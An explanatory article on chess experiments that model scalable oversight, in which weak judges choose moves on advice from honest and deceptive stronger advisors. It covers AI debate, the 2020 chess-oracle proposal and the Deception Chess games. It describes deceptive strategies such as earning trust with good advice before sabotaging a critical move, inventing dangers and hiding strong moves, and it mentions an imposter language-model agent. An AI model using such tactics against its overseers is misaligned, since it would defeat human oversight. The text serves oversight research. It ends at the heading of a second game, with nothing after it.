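# Chess experiments in which weaker players judge honest and deceptive advisors

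## The problem the experiments model, and the chess needed to follow them

Several people have run small chess experiments to find out whether a weak player can tell good advice from bad when the advisors are stronger. Some advisors want the player to win, while others want the player to lose and try to hide it. The organisers wanted to model people who depend on AI systems more capable than themselves and cannot be sure of those systems' aims. In the trials found so far, all the advisors were human, and so few people took part that the results are closer to anecdotes than to measurements.

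*AI debate*, by Willis, illustrates the problem with an exercise for readers of the forum LessWrong. The reader plays Black in a position where the two queens attack each other, and gets advice from two advisors, both supposedly powerful AIs. Advisor A recommends moving the black queen to the square c5, while Advisor B recommends capturing White's queen on b5 at once. One advisor is truthful and the other deceptive, and Willis wrote the words of both. A respondent of roughly club strength spent 20 to 25 minutes on the choice. Advisor A had supported its recommendation with a line (a sequence of moves and replies offered as evidence) of nine moves by each side. After about three moves, the respondent could no longer rule out a hidden trap and could only go with whichever advisor sounded more persuasive.

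The judge is the weaker player, who hears the advice and chooses the move. An honest advisor wants the judge to choose well, while a deceptive one wants to appear honest and still get the judge to choose badly. The skill gap is the difference in strength between judge and advisor.

### Supervising work one could not have done

Developers train many AI systems partly on human feedback. People rate a system's answers, and training makes the system more likely to give answers that people rate highly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the requirement that this feedback stay accurate even after the system has overtaken human experts. A rater who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one will reward answers that look right, and training will then produce more of them. The same difficulty arises outside training, whenever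 someone has to act on a plan, a proof or a program that they could not have written and can only partly check.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably check a more capable system. Kenton and colleagues define it in terms of training, as methods meant to use the growing abilities of AI to help people give accurate training signals to systems that surpass them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines it more broadly, as the question of whether an overseer with far fewer resources can evaluate and steer a stronger system, including when the overseer cannot reproduce its reasoning. The chess experiments fit the broader definition because they tested only how good the judges' verdicts were and did not use those verdicts to train an advisor.

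Debate is the best-known proposal. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries only to win. The proposal depends on the paper's claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The paper treats the claim as an empirical one that may be true in some settings and false in others.

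The theoretical case comes from an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how much work different problems take. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out. A judge working alone on a question q can compute only H(q). If a system proposes an answer x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds". If an opponent may then reply y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds", which means that some answer survives every objection. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, while the judge still does only quick checks. Irving and colleagues say that this is an analogy. Human judges are not algorithms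 and may, for instance, keep the beliefs they held before the debate.

Chess also has the structure "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move...", and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats any two-player game with one winner and one loser as a debate about who wins or which strategy is best. Irving and colleagues use the example of the board game Go. A novice can't assess a move recommended by a superhuman program, but a second copy of the program can offer a countermove, the first can answer, and so on to the end of the game, where the novice only has to count the score. A debate about a chess move also becomes a game of chess if it runs long enough, and the judge then needs to know only the rules. The interesting case is therefore an argument that stops earlier. Irving and colleagues point out that if the losing side can hold out for more than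 100 moves, a debate of 100 moves cannot show who was winning. For Willis's respondent, the limit was closer to three moves.

Their design doesn't force either debater to lie, since both may argue for the same answer. For experiments, though, they recommend deciding in advance which debater will be honest and which will lie, partly because human debaters may be inclined to tell the truth. If the honest debater then beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy. The chess experiments also assign these roles.

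Consultancy has a single advisor. In the standard version, which Kenton and colleagues use, the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and the incorrect answer the other half, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. A judge who believes every consultant will be right half the time, no better than guessing between two options. Consultancy is meant to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, where the rater cannot tell right from wrong, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes it an easy baseline for debate to beat.

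All of this concerns whether the judge's verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues point out that an advisor can leave the verdict correct and still influence what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which true things to mention and in what order. The chess trials do not test for this influence, because a judge succeeds in them by picking the right move.

### Is checking easier than doing?

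Much of the optimism about scalable oversight depends on the idea that evaluating an answer is easier than generating one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defence of OpenAI's alignment research, Leike (2022) argues that the principle holds very widely. One of his examples is spectator games, where people who could never play at the top level can still tell who is ahead. In chess, they look at which pieces are left and where they stand, though he grants that judging a position well can be difficult.

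The judge has to compare two moves before their consequences have appeared, which is harder than telling who is ahead. Good chess moves are also harder to verify than Sudoku solutions. Anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can check a completed grid, but showing that a chess move is good means having an answer to every sensible reply, and then to every reply after that. Most good moves have no short proof, though some do, such as one that forces checkmate in two.

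Leike adds two caveats that closely match the chess experiments. Inputs built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and a deceptive advisor builds such inputs. Evaluation may also be a good deal harder without feedback from the world, as when a reviewer must approve code without running it. A judge who cannot take a move back is in a similar position. This makes chess a fair test of the principle, and perhaps a severe one, because the judge knows the rules perfectly and sees the whole board but has to evaluate under the conditions in which Leike was least sure that evaluation stays easy.

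### Reading moves and evaluations

Players write a move as a piece and the square it goes to. The letters a to h name the columns of the board, called files, from White's left to White's right, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, starting from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a pawn has no letter. So h4 means a pawn moves to h4, and Qc5 means a queen moves to c5. An x marks a capture, so Qxb5 means a queen captures on b5. When a pawn captures, its file comes first, as in axb5. Rfd1 means the rook on the f-file, rather than the other rook, goes to d1. A plus sign marks check, an attack on the king that the opponent must answer immediately. Three dots before a move, as in ...Qxb5, mean that Black plays it.

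A chess engine is a program, such as Stockfish, that plays far above human level and scores positions in pawns. This score is called the evaluation. An evaluation of +2 means that White is better by about two pawns, −2 means that Black is, and 0 means that the position is level. White may not have two extra pawns at +2, because a safer king or more active pieces can be worth as much. Players usually count a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. The evaluation assumes strong play by both sides from then on, and the engine gives no reason for it.

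In the second position of Willis's exercise, White is to move. One advisor recommends h3, which moves a pawn one square, and the other recommends h4, which moves the same pawn two. Willis gave the evaluation as +2 after h3, −2 after h4, and 0 after two other candidate moves, Kh1 and g5. Playing h4 instead of h3 therefore leaves White about four pawns worse off and turns a probable win into a probable loss. A critical move is a point like this, where a wrong choice changes the likely result.

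An argument for a move can be tactical or positional. A tactical argument rests on concrete calculation. The advisor who wanted h4 claimed that Black could not safely capture a pawn in reply, because of this line: ...fxg4, Bh7+ Kh8, Ng6+ Kxh7, Nxf8+ Kg8, Nxe6. Three of White's four moves give check, so Black has few choices, and a patient judge with a board can verify every step. A positional argument rests on general judgement about features such as weak pawns, restricted bishops and good squares for knights. Advisor B in the first position says that the black knight will be ideally placed on c5 after the queens are exchanged, which no short sequence of moves can prove.

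In practice the two are mixed, which makes deception easier. The rival advisor in the second position followed nearly the same line, starting from Kh1, but went one move further, to Black's recapture on e6. By then White has won a rook for a knight and a pawn, a gain of one point on the usual count. The advisor nevertheless called Black slightly better, arguing that the blocked pawns suit Black's remaining knight and make it hard for White's rooks to become active. A judge could check every capture in a line like this and still misjudge the final position. Willis came to doubt that advisors could settle a dispute by trading tactical lines, because there are so many possible continuations. He did not think general principles would settle it either, because both sides could probably argue from them equally well.

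### Ratings and the skill gap

Chess organisations measure strength with ratings, most of them on the Elo scale or something close to it. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

| Rating gap (d) | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score | Ratio |
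|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 to 1 |

Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten. A player with a 100-point advantage can expect about 6.4 points over ten games, so a short match may well not reveal who is stronger. With an 800-point disadvantage, a player can expect about one point in a hundred games.

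These predictions are about whole games. A game contains dozens of decisions, many of them easy or unimportant, and two players hundreds of rating points apart will often choose the same move. A large skill gap is therefore weaker evidence about a single recommendation than about the result of a game, unless the recommendation is for a critical move.

Ratings from different organisations cannot be compared directly because they have no common zero. Each organisation's ratings describe results only within its own pool of players, and adding 200 points to everyone in a pool would change none of their predictions. Chess.com and Lichess are websites with their own ratings, USCF is the United States federation, and FIDE is the international one. Willis guessed that his exercise would suit players below 1900 on Lichess, which he treated as roughly equal to 1700 on Chess.com or 1500 FIDE. If his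 estimate is right, a player rated 1900 on Lichess and one rated 1500 by FIDE are about equal, but putting their ratings into the formula would give a gap of 400 points and a predicted score of 0.91 for the Lichess player.

### Why researchers chose chess

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they noted that a real skill gap was hard to arrange because AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks. They instead let the debaters see information that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues regard this substitute as limited because superhuman systems will presumably also reason better than their supervisors. In chess, the judge and the advisor look at the same board, but the advisor can see further ahead. Because there are players of every strength, an organiser can in principle also choose the size of the gap.

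Chess also lets an organiser check the advice afterwards, because an engine can now show which advisor recommended the better move. This is seldom possible with a disputed research plan. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research project AI Impacts, dates superhuman chess programs to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, and the rating of the best program on the Swedish computer chess list rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. Engine evaluations are not perfect, since nobody has solved chess, and a difference of a few tenths of a pawn between two moves can shrink or reverse when the engine searches deeper. A difference of four pawns, as between h3 and h4, leaves very little doubt about which move is better.

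## A 2020 proposal: chess oracles that may want the player to lose

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and two colleagues (2020) proposed a chess experiment with machine advisors instead of people playing a part. They hoped that someone would build two kinds of chess program, one designed to help the player it advises win and the other designed to make the player lose. The player would get advice from one of them for a whole game without knowing which kind it was.

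In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. Developers would restrict a very capable system to answering questions, over a controlled channel and within a length limit, until they had verified its aims. People could ask it how to cure cancer, but would treat its answer with suspicion. The chess oracles would be narrow versions, far stronger than the player at chess and incapable of anything else. The paper calls the honest advisor "friendly" and the deceptive one "anti-aligned".

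The player acts as the judge and faces an ordinary opponent. A random draw determines whether the advisor wants the player to win or lose, and the judge knows the odds. Miller and colleagues want those odds to be bad enough that a judge who always followed the advice would do worse than one who always ignored it. The judge can then benefit only by telling good advice from bad. The arrangement is a consultancy that lasts a whole game, so the judge can learn from how the advisor's earlier recommendations turned out.

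### Training the four players

The training would follow the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. It would involve four programs: a judge, an honest advisor, a deceptive advisor and an opponent. The judge has to be a program at first because the training takes millions of games. People could take over the role later, and their games could train the advisors further.

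The advisor sends the judge a message before every move. The message can contain one move, several moves, or moves with reasons, depending on the version of the experiment. The advisors are stronger than the judge because they have more computing power. Over many games, the judge would learn when to listen, the honest advisor would learn which good moves the judge will accept, and the deceptive advisor would learn which bad moves the judge will accept.

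The judge and the opponent should be equally strong without advice, so that any benefit from the advisor shows up in the results. Learning to handle an advisor will probably change how the judge plays chess, so using copies of one program in both roles would not guarantee equal strength. Miller and colleagues would test the two without advice and adjust their computing power until they played equally well. They would also train the opponent separately, so that it never learns to allow for the advisors, because people with a powerful oracle would probably begin by asking it about the natural world, which does not change its behaviour when someone has an oracle.

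To test whether the judge uses the advice, the experimenter can make it choose a move before it receives the message, then allow it only to keep that move or switch to one the advisor proposed. The main result would be the threshold probability of an honest advisor below which the judge ignores all advice. Miller and colleagues would consider 40% a worse result than 20%, because a judge with the lower threshold can still get some benefit from an advisor that is probably hostile.

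### When following the advice pays

A small calculation shows what such a threshold depends on. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let p be the probability that the advisor is honest, g the gain from following good advice and l the loss from following bad advice, both compared with the judge's own choice. Suppose for now that a deceptive advisor always gives bad advice and that the judge cannot evaluate the advice at all. Following pays only if

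p·g > (1 − p)·l, which is the same as p > l / (g + l).

Both g and l are in expected points, as in the rating formula. If good advice raises the expected score by 0.1 and bad advice lowers it by 0.3, the judge should follow advice only when p is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, following it gains an average of 0.05 from honest advisors and loses 0.15 to deceptive ones, a net loss of 0.1.

| Situation | g | l | Follow if p is above |
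|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Critical move in a winning position | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Nearly lost position | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| One prize behind ten doors | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last two rows correspond to cases in the paper. Bad advice can do little harm to a judge who is almost certain to lose, so the judge should follow even an advisor that is probably hostile. If a prize lies behind one of N doors and only the advisor knows which, the judge does better by following the advice whenever p is above 1/N. The judge needs no skill at evaluating advice in either case, so a low threshold can simply mean that the judge had little to lose. Miller and colleagues recognise that nothing useful can be learned from such cases. They suggest tracking the judge's own estimate of its winning chances, or using a version of Go in which the judge tries to maximise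 its score and so always has something to lose.

The assumption that a deceptive advisor always gives bad advice is unrealistic, because at p = 0.5 the judge in the first row would ignore everything and the advisor would achieve nothing. Suppose instead that only one in ten of the deceptive advisor's recommendations is bad. Any given recommendation then has a 5% chance of being bad, and following it gains the judge about 0.08 on average (0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.3). The judge therefore has good reason to listen, and the advisor can save its bad advice for a critical move.

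Good advice also builds trust. If a judge can tell afterwards whether a recommendation was good, and expects a deceptive advisor to give bad advice half the time, each good recommendation doubles the odds that the advisor is honest. Starting from even odds, two good recommendations bring p to 0.8, enough for an ordinary decision. Five bring it to 0.97, enough for the critical move in the second row. A more suspicious judge, who expects a deceptive advisor to behave perfectly until the critical move, learns nothing from the earlier good advice. That judge's p stays at 0.5, and refusing the advice at the critical move also means refusing an honest advisor's help.

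A deceptive advisor may need only one bad move. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating, cites evidence that a little well-timed engine help can have a disproportionate effect on a game, and well-timed sabotage should work the same way. Outside chess, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) tested people with a cybersecurity chatbot that gave good advice on three tasks and then bad advice on two. Eight participants carried out all the bad advice and four carried out some of it. Everyone got the good advice first, so the result does not show how much it contributed to their following the bad advice.

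Miller and colleagues point out that a deceptive advisor that starts with good advice may give the judge a position strong enough to win without further help. A trap can also fail if the opponent misses the refutation, because the judge then has time to discover it and stop listening. The advisor therefore needs moves that look good to this particular judge but turn out badly a few moves later. To find them, the advisor must know how people judge chess moves as well as which moves are best.

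### Can an honest advisor prove itself?

An honest advisor may also struggle to convince the judge, because the best move may look strange to a person and a deceptive advisor can repeat any reassurance an honest one gives. Giving reasons may not help much if the judge cannot follow them. According to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), engines often recommend lines that most players cannot take in. An honest advisor may have to skip the strongest move and recommend a weaker one that the judge will understand and play.

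Miller and colleagues analyse the problem with two ideas from game theory. The judge can work out which type of advisor is present if the two types behave differently (a separating equilibrium), but not if they behave alike (a pooling equilibrium). An honest advisor aims for separation, so it looks for advice that a deceptive one could not or would not give.

In their example, the judge opens two doors, one after the other, and the advisor suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. An honest advisor first suggests the door with the great prize. A deceptive advisor will not do the same, because no later deception could make up for giving the great prize away. A judge who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second suggestion, provided that honest advisors are not too rare to begin with.

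A second version of the game adds a trap that goes off only if the judge opens its door second, and that does more harm than the great prize does good. A deceptive advisor will give away the prize to earn the trust it needs for the trap. It can copy anything an honest advisor does to prove itself, so the judge can't tell them apart. Chess seems closer to this second game, since one blunder can cancel the benefit of thirty good moves. The most likely exceptions are recommendations that settle the game, such as a forced checkmate that the judge can check to the end.

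### Variations and reservations

Several of the suggested variations change what the judge hears. The judge could question the advisor, or receive unlabelled recommendations from both types of advisor at once, with the deceptive ones in the majority. The two advisors could also debate in front of the judge. Experiments outside chess give some reason to try debate, since Kenton and colleagues found that weak judges did much worse with a single advisor who argued for the wrong answer than with two advisors. In another variation, the deceptive advisor might want only to have the opponent's queen captured at some point, a goal that only sometimes agrees with the judge's.

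Miller and colleagues also propose tasks other than chess. The setup would need few changes for Go. In another task, the judge chooses inputs to a mathematical function and receives the output as a payoff. If the judge can calculate the output easily, a deceptive advisor can only waste a little time. If the judge can calculate it only for some inputs, an honest advisor will probably look for the best of those. The most interesting case is when the judge can only estimate the output. A suggestion that looks good is then probably much better or much worse than it looks, depending on whether the advisor is honest or deceptive. In a third task, the judge designs a cheap bridge for a physics simulation while a deceptive advisor tries to introduce a hidden flaw.

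A bridge design made to look sound and then collapse could also mislead real engineers, whether someone used it maliciously or mislabeled it by accident. A biological version, in which the advisor tries to pass off a deadly virus as beneficial, would be far worse. Miller and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be best to erase what the deceptive advisors have learned before anyone sees it.

They call the oracle approach in general only moderately promising, and expect that at best it would probably work for a short time. Practice against chess advisors would not prepare anyone for a system able to manipulate its controllers into acting against their own interests. Developers who outwitted a chess advisor might also wrongly conclude that they could handle a much more general system. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Miller and colleagues (2021) say that if players cannot make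 reasonable use of the chess oracles, the oracle approach is less likely to be useful. Success would be weaker evidence in the approach's favor, because it might not carry over to other tasks.

### Programs that lie by accident

An older puzzle, in Lipton and Regan's *Playing Chess With the Devil* (2015), is about how a weak player can use strong programs that are sometimes wrong. A player called Alice has a program that is perfect except in one position, where it picks a losing move although a winning one exists. Alice does not know which position that is and cannot judge positions herself, but she can still play perfectly. For each legal move, she makes the move on a board and lets the program play both sides to the end. If the program's recommended move leads to a loss and some other move leads to a win, she plays the other move. Otherwise she follows the recommendation.

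The method works because the program can be wrong only once. If it is wrong about the current move, it plays perfectly afterwards, so the trial games reveal a winning alternative. If it makes its error elsewhere, switching does no harm, because either the alternative also wins or the position was already lost. The method requires one trial game for each legal move. With 30 legal moves and trial games of 80 moves, the program has to choose about 2,400 moves for Alice to make one.

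In a harder version, Alice has two programs, one perfect and one that may make two errors, and does not know which is which. Lipton and Regan solve this for a choice between two moves when both errors lie on the same line of play. They leave open the case of unrelated errors and versions in which both programs make several errors.

These programs "lie" only in that they are sometimes wrong. Alice's method depends on their not adapting to her. A deceptive advisor that controlled the trial games could play one side badly to hide the refutation of its recommendation. The puzzle still suggests why Miller and colleagues wanted to know how useful questions are, since Alice catches the error by comparing the program's answers about different positions.

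### Humans choosing between engines

Lipton and Regan took their puzzle from freestyle chess, in which players may consult programs during the game. They wrote on 28 July 2015 that humans judging between several programs had been able to beat those programs playing alone, even when the human was far from a master. One player who won three tournaments had no chess rating. They said the human advantage had been clear "at least until recently".

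*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) refers to eight freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which teams of a human and a program, known as centaurs, consistently took first place. Programs were already stronger than any human at the time.

The remark probably no longer holds for the strongest engines. Correspondence players are allowed to use engines and have plenty of time to add their own ideas. Edwards (2023), then the new world correspondence champion, showed in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* games he had won with ideas the engines of the day had missed. He reported that since engines began to use neural networks, strong events have regularly ended without a single win. He owed one of his wins in the championship to a clerical error. This evidence is indirect, because his opponents had engines too and nobody entered an engine alone for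 comparison. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) argue in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that once an engine is far superior, a human who intervenes in its choice of moves has few chances to improve the result and many to spoil it.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated the choice between two advisors. Two programs, one trained to play like a human rated 1900, each recommended a move, and a third program, the manager, chose whenever they disagreed. When the two were about equally strong, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 per game alone, and a manager that evaluated their moves with a chess engine scored 0.48. Making the engine search deeper raised this only to 0.50, although at its deepest setting the engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves. A manager that had learned from results whose move to choose in which positions reached 0.54. With the most unequal pairs, neither manager did better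 than the stronger program did alone. No humans took part, but the simulation suggests that choosing between advisors becomes harder as the gap in their strength widens, even when neither is deceptive.

Freestyle chess poses an easier problem than the 2020 proposal, because all the programs are designed to win and a wrong choice usually does little harm. But it also sets a higher standard for success, since a centaur has to beat the engine, while the judge in the proposal only has to play better than they would without an advisor. The decline of centaurs therefore does not settle whether a judge could benefit from an advisor that may be hostile.

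### Nobody appears to have built them

Searches of research preprints up to October 2026 found no one who had trained the advisors that Miller and colleagues described, though they could have missed a project published only on a forum or personal website. The closest work found is *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), in which language-model agents discussed each chess move and voted on it. In 20 games per condition, with Stockfish set to a rating of 2200, four well-meaning agents finished with a median evaluation of +1.98 pawns. With an imposter arguing for weak moves, the median was −1.16. When there was no imposter, a warning that one agent might be an imposter cut the median to +0.47. The agents voted as peers, so no weaker judge had to decide whether to trust a stronger advisor. The 2023 games that put a judge in that position used human advisors.

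## Deception Chess: two full games with one honest advisor and two liars

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, suggested a chess experiment on Facebook to test whether advice from three experts helps people play better even when two of the experts are lying. The underlying question was whether people could let AI systems do their "alignment homework", the research needed to make such systems safe, without being able to trust what the systems tell them. A LessWrong user called Zane planned the experiment and asked for volunteers in a post titled *Lying to chess players for alignment*, which the forum's *Chess* index page dates to 25 October 2023. Zane published an account of the first game about two and a half weeks after Yudkowsky's suggestion.

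### A weak player, a medium opponent and three strong advisors

Zane's design has a weak judge (player A), an opponent (player B) and three advisors (role C). The opponent should reliably beat the judge, and each advisor should reliably beat the opponent. One advisor is honest and two are deceptive, but the judge doesn't know which is which. The advisors may give reasons and argue with one another, and the judge makes every move.

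Miller and colleagues had wanted a judge and an opponent of equal strength. Zane's design uses a stronger opponent, so the judge should lose without help. Ignoring all the advice is therefore not a safe choice, and a win suggests that the advice was useful. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had not asked for a stronger opponent, and that losing to a weaker one because of bad advice would be far more damning than losing to a player who would probably have won anyway. The reader proposed running the experiment both ways without telling the judge whether the opponent was stronger or weaker.

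Counting votes is unreliable because the liars are in the majority. Unanimous advice is more useful, since it includes the honest advisor's and the move can be bad only if that advisor is mistaken. Two advisors against one is harder to interpret. In a reply to *Deception chess*, a recruiting notice by LordWilmgaddark, a Chess.com member pointed out that if both liars push the same bad move, a judge who knows there are two liars can play the third advisor's move. LordWilmgaddark answered that the liars can give good advice at first and save the betrayal for a crucial move. The three advisors may also recommend three different moves.

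Another reader asked why Zane had not picked poker or backgammon, where hidden information or luck might make the judge easier to fool and the game more like the real world. Zane needed three levels of player, each of which would reliably beat the level below, and luck makes that difficult. According to figures another reader cited, a player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins 72.9% of the time in chess but only 53.6% in backgammon.

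### No engines and no trial games

Zane did not let the advisors use chess engines. The experiment was meant to test whether a judge could assess an advisor's reasoning, and an advisor who relays Stockfish's move may not know why it is good.

Some readers thought this gave up too much. A strong player with an engine can usually still explain a move, though sometimes wrongly. Engines would help liars set deeper traps, but would also help the honest advisor find convincing refutations. One reader expected the honest advisor to gain more, since ordinary engines search for good moves, not for bad moves that look good. Engines would also let everyone argue in more detail, and invented details are harder to keep consistent. The same reader expected the liars to win easily if only they had engines, or if they were much better at chess than the honest advisor.

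The more serious objection was that the advisors could settle a dispute by playing it out. If one advisor called a move a blunder and another called it excellent, the judge could tell them to play on from that position. With enough time, the judge could have the advisors play whole games before every move and copy the winner's choice. A liar could win those games only by playing well, so the judge would get good moves whoever won, unless two liars played each other and one lost on purpose.

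Zane ruled this out because the real problem has no trial runs. Nobody can test a plan for controlling AI in a distant galaxy and see whether the galaxy survives before deciding what to do on Earth. He rejected a betting market for the same reason, since advisors would stake money on positions and trial games would settle the bets.

The ban is hard to enforce because arguments about chess consist largely of moves. One advisor says a rook move fails because a knight can take the rook. Another answers that a queen move then wins, and the first replies with a bishop move that stops the attack. They are now playing the game out, which Irving and colleagues had said would happen in any long enough debate about a chess move. Readers suggested allowing each advisor one recommendation and one answer to a question, or allowing concrete lines only up to six half-moves deep and only generalities after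 that. Zane thought a short enough time limit might also work, but a short limit also leaves the judge less time, which caused trouble in the second game.

### Game 1: the judge wins

In *Deception Chess*, Zane describes a game in which he was the honest advisor, Aphyer and Adam Yedidia were the liars, and Alex was the judge. Someone else assigned the advisors' roles at random and told each of them privately. Adam finished the game only 90% sure that Zane was the honest one, so the liars apparently didn't know each other's roles and could not have planned a joint deception.

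Zane put Alex at very roughly 800 to 900 on the USCF scale and the advisors at 1500 to 1600. That gap was too small for any opponent to always beat Alex and always lose to the advisors. They chose Komodo 12, a Chess.com bot with an official rating of 1600. Zane considered that rating inflated and guessed 1200 to 1300 USCF. At the midpoint of each range, the rating formula gives Alex an expected score of about 0.09 against the bot and an advisor about 0.85. These figures depend on Zane's guesses, and Alex did not play the bot without advice for comparison.

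The group had three hours and used about two and a half. Alex played White and sent a screenshot after every move, and everyone talked in a shared chat. Aphyer and Adam knew the opening better than Zane did and began by recommending good moves. At move 7, Adam recommended a bishop move that the group rejected as too risky. He later suspected that this had exposed him as a liar, although an engine rated the move about as good as the one Alex played.

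White's first big mistake came at move 17, when White was a pawn ahead. Adam suggested pushing a pawn to d6, which was the most damaging deceptive advice in the game. Hardly anyone objected, and White followed it because Zane, the honest advisor, had missed the refutation too. Zane had looked at two replies, both good for White, but not at ...b6, which attacked the bishop protecting the pawn. The engine would then have retreated the bishop and given up the pawn. Zane suggested pushing the pawn to d7 instead, and Black took it five moves later.

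At move 21, Alex had to choose between two queen moves, the active Qd5 and the quieter Qd3. Zane and Adam favoured Qd5. Aphyer privately agreed that it was clearly best, so he argued against it. He told Alex that the queen might get trapped on d5, a danger he had made up, and that the recommendation was probably a plot by Zane to help Black. Alex believed him and played Qd3.

The danger was real. On d5, the queen would have stood between its own pawns on c4 and e4, and a black bishop could have reached d4 with the help of a check and cut off the queen's retreat down the file. Engine analysis after the game showed that Qd3 was the best move. Aphyer concluded that his advice had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game. Alex would have played that blunder if he had correctly identified the honest advisor and followed his advice.

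By move 30, White was two pawns ahead, and Zane recommended pushing a pawn to f7. This would give up the pawn to force exchanges, and Zane thought White would easily win the simpler endgame. Everyone distrusted a sacrifice that depended on a judgement about the endgame, so Alex moved his queen to c6 instead. Rejecting the advice did not hurt his position, and one move later he pushed the pawn to f7 anyway. With his queen on c6, the push won Black's queen for a rook and a pawn.

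Adam then admitted to being a liar and resigned. Aphyer, the other liar, resigned in a private message to Zane, who told Alex that the second liar had also given up. Zane then asked Alex which of the two remaining advisors had been honest, and Alex gave a 70% probability that it was Aphyer.

### How the judge chose, and why the liars failed

Alex focused on judging the moves and did not try to test the advisors. He did notice who had recommended moves that left him worse off, such as d6. He treated agreement among all three advisors as a strong signal, and he believed he had played only moves that at least one advisor recommended. Because he knew some of the advice was deceptive, he also avoided positions that looked risky, even when most of the advisors wanted them.

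Alex wrote in *Deception Chess* that the advisors often proposed moves he recognised as good but would not have considered himself. Comparing their proposals was much easier for him than finding a move. This fits the principle Leike defended, that evaluating is easier than generating, though Alex doubted that his result would carry over to a larger skill gap. The critical moments give only mixed support. Alex did not see what was wrong with d6, and at move 21 he chose correctly because of a danger described by someone who did not believe in it. His caution also contributed to that choice, since he had a general reason to prefer the quieter move.

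A judge who works this way can only choose among moves that someone has mentioned. Land, a FIDE Master who volunteered as an advisor, thinks players usually miss a strong move because they never see it, not because they consider and reject it. When he goes over games with students, he sometimes offers them three moves and asks which is best. They pick one and explain why, overlooking a fourth move that gives checkmate immediately. A deceptive advisor could exploit this by recommending a weak move over even weaker ones and not mentioning the strong one. An honest advisor provides some protection, as long as that advisor finds the strong move.

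Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest, earn Alex's trust and betray him late in the game. He did earn Alex's trust. Once, when Adam and Zane recommended the same move, Aphyer said that it was fine but that he might play another, and Alex played Aphyer's move without further discussion. But Aphyer had expected the bot to play better. It gave away about a pawn and a half in the opening and began to collapse after move 25. He thought he could probably have sabotaged Alex if the bot had lasted another 15 moves. He had steered Alex only towards slightly weaker moves, and he thought Adam's more aggressive approach was more effective.

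The missed opportunity shows the risk Miller and colleagues had seen in starting with good advice. The risk is greater because the liar can't know how long the game will last. Against a stronger opponent, the same behaviour might well have ended in a loss for Alex. The game is therefore weak evidence that a judge can resist a patient liar, because this liar never went on to give harmful advice.

Late in the game, Adam suggested moving the king to h1, which everyone thought was terrible. He felt unable to withdraw the suggestion because no one had shown him a concrete refutation, and an honest advisor who knew that the other two were liars would not give way merely because they disagreed. He kept recommending the move until it became a running joke. Another reader thought he could have stood by it while also naming an acceptable alternative. Adam doubted that it mattered much, since Alex barely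 trusted him by then.

The honest advisor also had trouble being believed. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about suspicious-looking moves such as f7, even when he thought they were right. As Miller and colleagues had foreseen, an advisor who wants the judge to win may do better by recommending something the judge will accept, but Zane thought it risky to help someone by being less than honest with them. A reader suggested that the advisor could say f7 looks best, admit that it looks suspicious, and recommend another move for a judge who does not want to rely on the advisor's honesty. A liar could copy this, but it would at least let the honest advisor stay candid and keep some influence. Land doubts that a judge can learn much from whether advice looks suspicious, because almost any human advice can appear deceptive against a reasonably strong opponent.

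Zane called the result a hopeful sign but gave several reasons not to trust it. The skill gap was smaller than he wanted, the time was short, and a hostile AI would be unlikely to correct an honest advisor's blunder by accident. He also expected AI systems to have many more chances to deceive people than Aphyer and Adam had, and one success might be enough. Aphyer thought he had played his part too badly for anyone to learn much about a superhuman deceiver from the game.

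### Game 2: the judge loses

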